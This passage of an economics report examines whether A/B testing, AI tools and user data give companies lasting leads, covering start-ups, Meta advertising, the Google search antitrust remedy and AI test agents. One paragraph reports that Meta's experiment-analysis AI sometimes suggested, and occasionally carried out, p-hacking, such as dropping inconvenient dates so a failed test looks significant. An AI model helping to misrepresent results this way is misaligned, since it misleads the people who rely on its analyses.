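The accounts also disagree about who benefits most. The Duke release says that small, early-stage companies without funding could gain the most, while the draft finds that the youngest companies gain nothing on average. Testing helps followers catch up if the weakest companies gain most, but it widens the gap if established ones do.

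### Whether cheap tools can keep rivals out

Hasan himself makes the case for compounding in *Can 1% Improvements Transform Your Business?*, a podcast from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. He points out that improving by 1% every day for a year multiplies the starting point by about 38 (1.01 to the power of 365). He adds that rivals can easily copy one or two big changes but not hundreds of little ones that outsiders can't see, so the accumulated changes become a barrier to entry.

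The study's figures are far below 38. The top of its published range, doubling in a year, is an improvement of about 0.19% a day, and the draft's 11% is about 0.03% a day. Koning and colleagues followed start-ups for only six quarters after they adopted A/B testing, which is too short to show whether the gain keeps growing.

The argument about copying is better. If outsiders can't tell which changes mattered, the company loses little of its lead to imitation, so *s* in the lead equation is low. But a rival can rent the same tool and find its own improvements. A company that tests gets ahead of its rivals and stays ahead as long as they don't test.

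A lasting advantage would have to come from something harder to buy, such as good ideas to test or the discipline to act on the results. *The Politics of Experimentation* (Hall and Hasan, 2020) found that a start-up's gains from testing depend on how it makes decisions. Start-ups gained least when decisions were centralized and relied too heavily on other teams' input, or when every team decided for itself. Those that grew with less risk left most decisions to their teams but had a single authority set consistent thresholds for adopting a change.

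Wang and Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, studied 1,800 Chinese start-ups between 2011 and 2020. The lean start-up method means showing customers a rough product early and improving it based on their reactions. Companies that used both AI and this method developed more products in less time, while using only one brought limited benefit.

The type of AI had to suit the type of testing. AI that searches for new opportunities helped companies release new products when they also built prototypes, and AI that refines existing work helped them improve those products when they also ran A/B tests. Wang and Wu argue that AI learns from existing data, which is scarce for a truly new product, and that prototypes and tests supply more. The results held when Wang and Wu used local government policies that encouraged AI as an outside reason for adopting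 it, which makes it less likely that better companies simply chose both AI and testing.

People who learn to test well at one company can take that skill to the next, though. Koning and colleagues measured experience by the number of other start-ups where a founder had worked, so the skill in their data came from other companies.

The best evidence that such knowledge spreads between companies is a randomized trial, *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Koning gave 515 fast-growing start-ups the same access to leading AI models, with free credits and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

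The companies that read the case studies found 44% more uses for AI and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, though from a low base. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a summary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a company that went from zero to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week program.

This supports the idea that skill matters more than access, since the two groups had identical tools. But that skill is hard to use as a barrier, because the researchers taught much of it through a set of case studies. Some companies used the case studies better than others. Revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of companies, so shared knowledge can still widen the gap between the best companies and the rest.

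### Do the gains go to companies that were already large?

Start-ups are all fairly small, so studying them can't show whether size itself is an advantage. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) covers publicly traded American companies outside the technology sector. It measures investment in AI by the share of each company's employees whose résumés showed AI skills, and compares changes in that share with changes in the company's sales between 2010 and 2018.

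Companies that invested more in AI grew faster. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of AI workers was associated with about 20% more sales over the eight years, or roughly 2% a year. The growth came from new products, and these companies also gained more trademarks and product patents. Costs rose in line with sales, and productivity didn't change.

Companies might hire more AI specialists because they are already growing. To separate this from the effect of investing in AI, Babina and colleagues used the fact that companies tend to keep recruiting from the same universities. A company that had long hired from a university with strong AI research could find AI graduates more easily once demand took off, whatever its own prospects. Companies with such ties grew faster after 2010 but not before, which suggests that investing in AI caused at least part of the growth.

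They then divided the companies into thirds by their number of employees in 2010:

| Size in 2010 | Extra sales growth per standard deviation of AI investment |
|---|---|
| Smallest third | none |
| Middle third | 20% |
| Largest third | 23% |

Babina and colleagues take this as a sign that AI gives an advantage to companies with a lot of data. They describe a "positive feedback loop" in which large companies invest more in AI and grow larger as a result.

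The details make the loop look weaker. The middle third gained almost as much as the largest, so nearly all the difference is between the smallest third and everyone else. This looks more like a minimum size for benefiting from AI than an advantage that keeps growing with size. Sales rose two to three years after an increase in AI hiring, then stayed at the new level for the rest of the five years studied. That estimate holds AI hiring in other years fixed, so any compounding would have to come from companies spending their extra revenue on more AI. A rival with enough money could do the same, so in the lead equation much of the effect belongs in *e*.

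Industries that invested more in AI became slightly more concentrated. When an industry's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation, the leading company's share of sales tended to rise by 1.4 percentage points over eight years, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Census data that include private companies show a larger rise in concentration, though these industries may also have changed in other ways.

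These figures are from a period when a company using AI usually had to hire specialists and have its own training data. A start-up can now rent a capable model, as the companies in the 2026 trial did. In that trial, the companies that read the case studies also asked for 39.5% less outside capital than the others, while their demand for labor stayed the same. Antoine Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, a summary of a June 2026 paper by Hyunjin Kim and Koning, reports that venture-backed start-ups built around AI have 25% fewer employees than others. If a company can grow with less money and fewer people, an established rival's greater resources are less of an advantage.

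Other recent work suggests that the benefits of AI have also broadened. Morse and Nain (2026) find that companies that build AI into their own inventions grow faster in output, profits and employment, through better processes as well as new products. Babina and colleagues found no gain from better processes in the 2010s.

However, cheap access to testing tools doesn't guarantee that small companies will use them. These tools have been on sale for well over a decade but remain most common on the busiest websites. Convert, which sells such tools, cites BuiltWith data in *30 A/B Testing & CRO Stats Every Optimizer Should Know in 2026* showing them on 32% of the 10,000 largest sites, 21% of the top 100,000 and about 0.2% of all websites.

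## Advertisers testing on Facebook, and the platform that learns from them

Advertisers on Facebook don't have to buy testing software. Meta, which owns Facebook, provides the tools, sells the ads and decides who sees each one. It therefore has the results of every advertiser's tests, while each advertiser sees only its own.

### Do advertisers who test do better?

Runge, Geinitz and Ejdemyr, in *Experimentation and Performance in Advertising*, surveyed large companies that had a Facebook representative advising them on ads and measurement. The industries they list contain about 6,500 advertisers. They counted only lift tests, which measure how many purchases a company's ads caused. In these tests, Facebook withholds the ads from a random group of users and compares that group's purchases with those of users who could see the ads.

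Most of these companies ran no lift tests. In e-commerce, the industry that spent the most, 22% ran at least one in a year. Those companies ran about 15 each and spent 9% of their ad budget on the campaigns they were testing. In other industries, the share ranged from 1.4% to 29.4%. *It's time to close the experimentation gap in advertising* (Campbell, Runge and colleagues, 2022) also reports that marketers test too little, even though they know testing works.

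The survey's main performance measure is purchases per $1,000 of advertising, with each purchase credited to the last ad the buyer clicked. Among 776 e-commerce advertisers, each additional test was associated with about 2% more purchases per dollar in the same year, and each additional test before that year with about 3% more. Neither result is strong, because if testing made no difference, chance would still produce a link at least this large about 7% of the time for same-year tests and 11% for earlier ones.

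The 3% figure may reflect newer tests rather than lasting benefits from earlier ones. A company that tested in one year probably tested in the next as well, and the calculation doesn't separate the effects of earlier and later tests.

Runge and colleagues warn that their study is observational, so it can't show that testing caused the difference. Companies that test may simply be better at advertising. Facebook also had a financial interest in the result, because it earns more when advertisers believe its ads pay off. It supplied the data and funding, and all three researchers worked there.

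The gain per test was smaller for companies that had already spent more on Facebook, and this pattern was statistically significant in five of the ten largest industries. If testing caused the gains, it helped the smaller advertisers in this group more than the biggest ones.

### Why part of the gain goes to Meta

Each time a user is about to see an ad, Facebook auctions the slot among the advertisers trying to reach that person. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) that the winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how likely the ad is to get the result the advertiser wants. A better ad can therefore win with a lower bid, at least until rivals improve their ads too.

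This example uses invented numbers and a simplified auction. Two shoe companies, A and B, compete for the same 10,000 ad views. Each earns $20 per sale before ad costs and bids what the views are worth to it. The winner pays the loser's bid. Testing makes a company's ads 20% more effective.

| Who tests | Worth to A | Worth to B | Winner pays | A's profit | A's sales per $1,000 of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
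| Neither | $110 | $100 | $100 | $10 | 55 |
| Only A | $132 | $100 | $100 | $32 | 66 |
| Both | $132 | $120 | $120 | $12 | 55 |
| Only B | $110 | $120 | $110 | $0 | no ads shown |

While only A tests, its profit more than triples. Once B tests too, the price rises by $20, so A keeps only $2 of the $22 that its better ads are worth, and Meta gets the rest. But A has to keep testing, because otherwise B would win the views.

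Company A's sales per $1,000 of ads, the kind of measure the survey used, rise by 20% when only A tests and return to 55 when both companies test. In every industry in the survey, at least 70% of advertisers ran no lift tests, so the survey measured the value of testing when most rivals don't test. The gain would probably shrink if everyone tested.

Meta's share depends on how close the competition is. If the views were worth only $40 to B at first, B's improvement would raise the price by $8, and A would keep $14 of its $22. In the lead equation, rising prices add to *s*. A's better ad works as well as before, but A earns less from it because rivals have improved too.

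### Small effects in noisy sales

Advertisers also have trouble finding out which ads work. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 randomized experiments, most run with Yahoo, on ads by large American retailers and financial companies.

A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. With a profit margin of 50%, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. But sales varied widely, averaging $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. In a test of 2 million people, half of whom saw the ads, the company would very probably detect that the ads had some effect. In a test of 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74% of the time.

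Measuring whether ads make money is even harder. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. In the final version of the research, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is more than 100 percentage points wide. An estimated return of 20% could therefore mean anything from a 30% loss to a 70% gain.

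Lewis and Rao conclude that experiments will favor massive companies, because only they can run large enough ones. But size also makes measurement harder, because a $1 million ad needs the same extra sales to earn a given return at any company with the same margin, and those sales are harder to detect in a bigger company's total. Lewis and Rao imagine a Super Bowl ad that a company could show to a random half of viewers. With a 50% margin, a company would need revenue above about $2.1 billion a year to afford the ad, but below about $3.5 billion to distinguish a 10% return from zero.

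A test can still be valuable if it shows that ads are losing money. Lewis and Rao describe an experiment in which researchers at eBay varied its search advertising by region. For searches that didn't include eBay's name, the researchers estimated that the ads lost 68 cents of every dollar spent, though they couldn't rule out a small profit. When an advertiser cuts ads like these, it keeps the savings and the platform loses the revenue.

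### How tests produce false winners

Many people stop a test as soon as the result looks good, but each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. If someone checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% threshold, a change that does nothing will appear to have an effect about 19% of the time.

*p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) looked for p-hacking in 2,101 commercial experiments on Optimizely. Another version, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimates that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the tests affected, this raised the share of winning results that were false from 33% to 40%.

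Even without early stopping, a third of the winners would have been false, because about three-quarters of the changes did nothing. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* found a similar pattern in 2,766 website experiments. It estimates that 18% to 25% of results that pass the 5% significance threshold are false, mostly because about 70% of the changes had no effect.

The evidence on early stopping is mixed. *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* examined 2,270 experiments by 242 companies on another platform and found essentially no sign of it. The paper suggests that companies may have learned to avoid the mistake, or may have a financial reason to. These were all tests of websites and online shops, but an advertiser that stops its ad tests early runs the same risk.

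### Two ads, two audiences

Ad tests also have a problem that website tests usually avoid. Suppose a gym tests an ad showing a weightlifter against one showing a yoga class. Meta randomly divides users into two groups, but its system then picks the people in each group who seem most likely to respond to that group's ad. If the yoga ad brings in more members, the gym can't tell whether the ad was better or just reached people who were more likely to join.

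Burtch and colleagues measured this uneven delivery in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms. They compared each version's audience on 86 characteristics, including age, sex and the data Meta uses to predict responses to ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In lift tests, that happened in only 0.16% of comparisons, because both groups go through the same selection and Meta withholds the ad from one of them at the last moment.

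Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. They defend the design because it shows advertisers who plan to keep using Meta's system how each ad will perform when that system chooses the audience. That is fair, but the test doesn't show why one version won, so an advertiser can't count on the same ad winning on another platform. A/B tests on Meta also have no group that sees no ads, so the winner may be the ad that reached more people who would have bought anyway.

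Advertisers can make the comparison cleaner by giving both versions the same goal, audience and budget. Even then, the people who saw each version differed meaningfully in 14% of comparisons when the goal was sales, and in 5% when it was only product awareness. To get matching audiences, advertisers also had to show each person the ad about once and use a single still image per version. Only three tests in the main sample met all these conditions. An advertiser that wants a clean comparison therefore has to give up much of the targeting it is paying for, and it can compare its audiences only by age and sex.

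### What Meta learns from everyone's tests

The A/B tests in that sample all began within about 12 weeks, an average of more than 2,000 a day. By comparison, the e-commerce companies in the earlier survey that ran lift tests averaged 15 a year. Facebook used the results of well over 10,000 advertisers' experiments to train the model that estimates how many purchases an ad caused, according to Runge and colleagues.

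Results from many advertisers' tests can also substitute for tests a company never ran. Kellogg Insight's *Here's a Cost-Effective Way to Tell If Your Digital Ads Are Working* describes a model that Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Moakler built using nearly 1,000 randomized trials of Facebook ads. It combines the trials with routine data such as clicks to predict the true effect of untested campaigns. This is pooled learning in Hagiu and Wright's sense, and Meta controls the pooled data. It also weakens the advantage of advertisers that test, because what Meta learns from their tests can help companies that don't.

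Even without formal tests, Meta learns from people's past behavior to predict who will respond to each ad. Its Advantage+ tools also choose audiences automatically and try out variations of an advertiser's pictures and text. As Meta takes over this work, advertisers have fewer decisions left where being good at testing could give them an edge.

None of these studies measures whether all this data helps Meta pull away from other ad platforms. But Gordon and his co-authors found that a small number of trials helps a lot, which suggests that Meta learns less from each additional test.

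### AI agents that run and analyze tests

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used the agent from *A/B Agent* to tune the recommendations in its shopping service. The agent used the results of each live test to decide what to try next. It finished five rounds in 8 days, while human experts finished ten in 14 days. Its final version raised the value of sales by 4.8%, compared with 2.7% for the experts' version, but the margins of error overlap (2.4% to 7.3% for the agent and −0.2% to 5.6% for the experts). The agent's result was also the best of five, so it is probably overstated in the same way as Bing's winning tests.

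The agent saved time by needing fewer rounds than the experts. Each round took about as long, averaging 1.6 days for the agent and 1.4 for the experts, because both had to wait for shoppers to respond.

Kuaishou's researchers also tested whether the agent improved as it gained experience. The agent consults records of past experiments, and an AI judge scored its proposals 21% lower without them. But as the average number of records grew from about 70 to 576, the agent's advantage over the same AI model working without them grew only from 2.9 points to 3.2. The tasks also changed over that time, so even this small rise may not come from experience. Eight times as many records came with an advantage only 8% larger, which suggests a small *f* in the lead equation.

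Faster testing can also do hidden damage. The agent's second version raised clicks by 1.2%, but all four of the measures Kuaishou tracks to catch side effects, including time spent watching videos, fell slightly. The falls were small enough to be chance, and the final version reversed them. *Seesaw Experimentation* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2024) shows how such losses could add up if a company didn't track them. Suppose the average new idea lowers both sales and user satisfaction by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two effects are unrelated. A company that adopts every idea that raises sales gains about half a point of sales per adopted idea and loses a full point of satisfaction. If its priority later switches to satisfaction, it loses sales in the same way, so the company gets steadily worse even though every adopted change won its test. Li and colleagues propose adopting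 only ideas whose measured gain exceeds the expected hidden loss, which here is 1 point.

In November 2026, Meta published *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI agent that helps Meta's staff analyze their experiments but leaves launch decisions to them. The AI model chooses which analyses to run, while ordinary code calculates every reported number, so the model has less opportunity to make up a result.

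The agent was good at finding faults. In ten minutes it worked out that one measure was counting some data twice, which would otherwise have taken a day. Its answers improved when Meta's team limited it to documents that experts had checked, because a larger collection contained outdated and contradictory material. The team had hoped that the agent would eventually make decisions and come up with things to test, but most requests were more routine, and 45% simply asked for results.

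The AI did worse where Meta couldn't check its output automatically. When it drafted answers for an internal question forum, without a template to follow or figures to cite, the answers were noticeably less accurate. In some sessions, it also suggested ways to make a failed test look successful, such as leaving out days with bad results. Some staff asked it to find any seven-day period in which their change looked significant, or a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date, and occasionally it did. Such searches used to take an analyst hours, which limited how many people tried them, but they now take seconds. Meta has begun auditing completed sessions for these requests.

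Staff may have a financial reason to test worthless changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, model a company that pays engineers a bonus for each change it launches. Under a typical rule, a worthless change has a 1-in-40 chance of passing its test by luck. With a $10,000 bonus, testing it earns the engineer $250 on average, so the engineer benefits from running the test if they value their effort at less than that. AI agents reduce the effort, which makes more worthless tests worth running for the engineer. Giving engineers a share of each change's long-run value doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company can't charge them the full cost of a harmful change. They find that the best contract often still includes a launch bonus, set low enough that testing a bad idea isn't worth the effort.

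## Google Search: does more user data keep a leader ahead?

Google learns from people who search much as Meta learns from advertisers who test. It records what each person typed, which results they clicked, how long they stayed and whether they came back to try another link. It then uses these records to rank results for the next person who types the same thing. Better results should attract more users, who leave more records, while rivals with fewer users fall further behind. A US court has ruled that this loop helped protect Google's monopoly.

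### The loop in the case against Google

In 2024, federal district judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarizes his findings on scale. This is the winning side's account, though the government points out that Google has not challenged most of these findings as factual errors.

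Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. It trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, an amount that would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect. User data helps a search engine choose which sites to index, interpret misspelled searches, answer rare ones and run large experiments on new features. The government quotes Google's chief scientist as saying, "We don't have better algorithms than anyone else. We just have more data."

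In Mehta's account, the feedback loop involves money as well as data. More searches bring in more advertising revenue, and Google spent much of that revenue on becoming the default search engine in browsers and on phones, which brought in more searches. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined. The deals covered about half of American searches, and another 20% came from people who had downloaded Google's own browser, Chrome, which also has Google as its default.

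Google replies that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square". According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most ad revenue. Google has also long argued that extra data soon stops improving results. Mehta agreed that a company doesn't break the law just because its rivals can't gain market share, but he objected to the contracts that kept them out. The U.S. Department of Justice adds that Google never persuasively explained why it paid $26 billion a year for defaults if rivals had no chance of winning them.

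Mehta found that the extra searches Bing gets as the default in Microsoft's own browser improved its desktop results until they were nearly as good as Google's. This supports both sides, because more searches helped Bing, but it almost caught up with far fewer than Google had. Mehta also found that even a small amount of data can noticeably improve a small search engine. Both findings are consistent with the idea that extra data helps a search engine most when it has little.

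### Paying Google users to try Bing

A court can't easily tell how much of Google's lead comes from quality, from habit and from data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to separate these sources. In spring 2024 they recruited Americans who search on a desktop or laptop, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who searched often enough, had one consistent search engine and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

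The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or to one of three treatments:

- **Active choice.** The researchers asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% switched to Bing.
- **Switch bonus.** They offered people $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again with no money at stake. At $10, 58% switched. Of those, 33% stayed with Bing after the two weeks.
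- **Default change.** They offered people $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. The offer persuaded 81%, and two months later Bing still had 46% of those people's searches.

People in the first two groups all made a free choice, but those who took the bonus made theirs after using Bing for two weeks, so the difference comes from experience. In an exit survey of people who stayed with Bing after the bonus ended, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had become used to it. But Bing users whom the researchers paid to try Google ended up using it about as much as Bing users who had only made an active choice, which suggests that they already knew what Google was like.

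Inattention helps keep people on their default search engine. Among people in the default-change group who were still using Bing at the end of the study, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, and 38% said they preferred it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their default.

They then built a model of how people choose between the two search engines and used it to simulate changes to the market. The last column below gives the estimated value to users, per person per year.

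| Simulated change | Google's share of US desktop searches | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

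Removing every obstacle on the users' side would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Google would keep three-quarters of the market because most people prefer it, some of them strongly. Paying people $1 to use Bing for two weeks gave it 31% of searches during that time, and even a $25 payment left Google with about a quarter.

Being the default search engine helps Google mainly because people who never try Bing don't find out that they underrate it. This advantage doesn't depend on Google learning from its users, and it would persist if Google stopped improving its results, at least until people noticed.

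### What Google's data would do for Bing

To measure the value of data itself, Allcott and colleagues took a random sample of 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of in the previous year and followed them in Bing's logs for the next 12 months. They measured quality by the click-through rate, defined as the share of searches in which the person clicks the top result.

The researchers counted only the changes in clicks that came from changes in the top result, because a simple comparison of early and late searches would be misleading. People who look up a news story on its first day may click more than those who look it up a month later to check the date, however good the ranking is.

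The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches. With Google's data, Bing's rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, according to one estimate.

With a logarithmic return, every doubling of the data brings the same improvement. Going from 1,000 past searches to 2,000 helps as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. A company with nine times as much data as its rival therefore gains only a ninth as much from one more search. The leader's advantage doesn't compound, because each new search helps it less than it would help the rival.

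But the gap can still widen if the rival loses users. The next table assumes that two companies share the whole market and that each doubling adds half a percentage point to the click-through rate, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Leader's share | Leader's searches for each of the rival's | Leader's click-through advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.0 points |
| 90% | 9 | 1.6 points |
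| 95% | 19 | 2.1 points |
| 99% | 99 | 3.3 points |

The gap in click-through rate depends only on the ratio of the two companies' searches, so it stays the same if both companies double their searches. When the leader's share rises from 90% to 95%, its click-through rate improves by only 0.04 points, while that of the rival, which has lost half its searches, falls by half a point. A leader can therefore widen the gap by depriving its rival of data, even though it learns almost nothing more itself. This is close to Mehta's reasoning about the default deals.

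Whether that becomes a self-reinforcing loop depends on how many users leave when results get worse. To test this, Allcott and colleagues had the browser extension secretly reverse the order of the unpaid results on every Bing page for half of the people in the $10 group. Clicks on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, about 12 times the gain that Bing could expect from Google's data. People rated Bing's results as worse, but its market share fell by only about 3.4 points, and the true effect could be anything from zero to 9 points. If market share changes in proportion to clicks, Google's data would bring Bing about 0.3 points of market share, or 0.8 at most. Mehta's 2024 ruling cites internal Google experiments suggesting that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

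In the simulations, letting search quality respond to market share increases the effect of any other change by only about 1%. If Bing gained 10 points of share, the extra data would bring it roughly another 0.1 points. For the loop to grow without limit, the data would have to bring at least another 10 points. In the lead equation, the part of *f* that comes from search data is therefore close to zero in this market.

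Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. Their data covers only new search terms, so they extrapolated the curve to popular ones. They also measured only how much click records improve the ranking of results. This leaves out other advantages of scale, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users. It also leaves out general improvements to the results page, such as those Bing finds through A/B tests, although Bing's tests suggest that extra users add little there too. When the researchers assumed that users respond to quality as strongly as their experiment allows, the effect of sharing data grew but stayed small.

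Another reason for caution about the findings is that the experiment covered only desktop computers, and people may be slower to change search engines on a phone. It also measured how people responded to worse search results over weeks, but a slow decline in quality might take years to drive them away.

The researchers have ties to both Google and Microsoft. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and Leon Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Matthew Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for Google and has belonged to a Microsoft-funded research network. Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Allcott and Gentzkow have since filed their own brief in Google's appeal, and their co-author Tobias Salz has joined a different one. At least their conclusion about data isn't the one Microsoft would choose, since Bing would be among the first to benefit if Google had to share its data.

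### Rare searches

Other economists think data matters more, and their main evidence comes from unusual searches. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and changed only how much data on past searches it could use. Outside assessors then rated results from Cliqz, Google and Bing for the same German searches, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

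For popular searches, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's, and more data barely improved them. Rare searches made up 74% of the traffic in the study. On these, Google's results were only slightly worse than on popular searches, while Cliqz's were much worse, and more data improved Cliqz's results substantially. Klein and colleagues conclude that a small company can match Google's algorithm but not its data on rare searches.

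The 74% depends on what counts as rare. In Bing's logs, terms that people searched for fewer than 100 times in a year accounted for 38.7% of searches. A term may also look rarer to a small search engine because it has fewer users.

The studies disagree less about the learning curve. He et al. compared the logs of two large search engines in 2017 and found that going from 300 past searches of a term to 1,900 raised the click-through rate by about 2 points. The curve in Allcott and colleagues implies 1.5 points for the same increase. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) studied Yahoo and found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search of a term and the 5,000th, where Allcott's curve implies 6.1. Allcott and colleagues, who are the most doubtful about data sharing, therefore estimate a steeper curve than Schaefer and Sapi do.

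Schaefer and Sapi add that a search engine learns faster from each search when it can also track individual users over time. Few rivals can do this on Google's scale, and an estimate that only counts searches leaves out this advantage. However, a 2019 study of German searches, cited by Klein and colleagues, found that Google tailored results to people's regions but rarely to individuals.

In a field experiment in China, Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a smaller company's search engine that normally combined its own records with data from the market leader. When they cut off the leader's data for a random group of users, clicks on the search engine's suggestions fell by 4.6%, give or take 0.3. The gain that Allcott and colleagues predict for Bing, from 23.5% to 24.8%, is a proportional rise of about 5.5%. The two measures differ, but both suggest that access to a leader's data increases clicks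 by about 5%.

The main difference between the two camps is that only one tested whether better results would persuade people to switch. Klein and colleagues measured only quality. Allcott's team tested switching, but for Bing, which already has a good index and hundreds of millions of searches to learn from. A start-up with a thousandth of Google's searches would be much lower on the curve relating data to search quality. Data seems to do more to keep out new search engines than to push Google further ahead of Bing.

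That barrier may still be hard to cross. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of searches itself, but it closed within four years of launching. Mehta blamed its failure partly on its lack of access to default placements, which would have brought it users and therefore data.

### What Google has to share

On September 2, 2025, Mehta decided how to restore competition, and on December 5 he entered the final judgment. Google may still pay to be the default, but it can't demand exclusivity, and its partners must be free to change the default every year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google must also provide three things to companies that qualify:

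1. A one-time copy of certain data from its search index, to help rivals start building their own.
2. Certain records of what users search for and click on, which Google uses as raw material for improving its results. Google doesn't have to share data that is largely the product of its own engineering.
3. Search results and text ads for rivals to show on their own sites, for five years. In the first year, a rival can use Google's results for up to 40% of its searches, and the limit falls after that.

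Google receives payment for all of this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) requires qualifying companies to meet security standards, accept regular privacy audits, pose no risk to national security and show that they plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising. Judge Mehta also accepted Google's request that companies requalify every year, in case one takes the data and abandons its plans. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to do so easily.

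OpenAI is on that list because Mehta included AI companies whose products answer questions on a wide range of topics. Chatbots barely came up in the 2023 trial, but by 2025 he saw them as a threat to Google's position and didn't want Google to use its dominance in search to win the chatbot market too. Google's records of rare searches may well be more useful to these companies, which have little search history of their own, than to Bing.

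A committee of technical experts advises on how the sharing should work, including how often Google hands over user data. In May 2026 the parties were still arguing about procedure. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) settled how much of its rivals' confidential information Google could see when objecting to the committee's advice. Judge Mehta mostly sided with the government because he feared companies would tell the committee less if Google could read everything.

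### Too little or too much

The federal government and the states think the remedy is too weak because Google can go on paying for defaults. Mehta acknowledged that Google can outbid its rivals, so Apple and the others will have good reason to stay with it. He rejected a ban on payments because it might hurt the companies that receive them. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that he should have made sure the remedy restored competition before weighing harm to others, as antitrust law requires. The states warn that Google could buy future defaults with the profits of its past violations, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

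Simulations by Allcott and colleagues suggest that the government is right that defaults move the market, but that banning Google from paying for them could hurt users. They expect that Microsoft would then win most of the defaults, which would cut Google's share by 39 points and leave many people with a search engine they like less, at an average cost of $73 per person per year. They estimate that making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would cut Google's share by 15 points at almost no cost to users, but they admit that this would be hard to put into practice.

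Google thinks the remedy goes much too far. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) describes six years of obligations to give competitors access to assets that Google spent more than two decades and billions of dollars building. Google also argues that Mehta should have worked out how much ground its rivals would have gained without the illegal contracts, and restored only that. The government replies that nobody can reconstruct a market as it would have been without a decade of violations, and that the law doesn't require judges to do so.

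Mehta narrowed the government's proposal partly out of concern that companies will invest less in search if they have to share the data they collect. Prüfer and Schottmüller's theory predicts the opposite, because a follower with access to the leader's data has a reason to keep investing, and the leader then has to respond. Their argument depends on a strong data loop. If the loop is as weak as Allcott's team estimates, sharing data with Bing would do little for innovation, and Google would lose little by it.

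Klein and colleagues consider mandatory data sharing necessary for more competition in search, but probably not sufficient. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already includes such a rule, which since March 2024 has given rival search engines the right to request data on users' searches from the largest ones.

### The appeal

Google appealed in January 2026, and the government and the states filed cross-appeals to seek the ban on payments. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026. According to the government's final brief, filed on October 21, the court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

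If Google wins its appeal outright, it will also no longer have to share data. If the government wins its cross-appeal, Mehta will probably have to decide again whether Google can keep paying to be the default search engine.

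## Quantitative trading: edges that fade and one fund whose edge lasted

Rival search engines can't see the records that Google learns from, but anyone can buy decades of share prices and company accounts. A trading firm that acts on a discovery also moves prices in a way that makes the discovery less valuable. Quantitative trading firms, which buy and sell according to statistical rules, have experimented under these conditions for decades. Most of the advantages they find fade, and economists have measured how fast.

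### Testing a signal on the past

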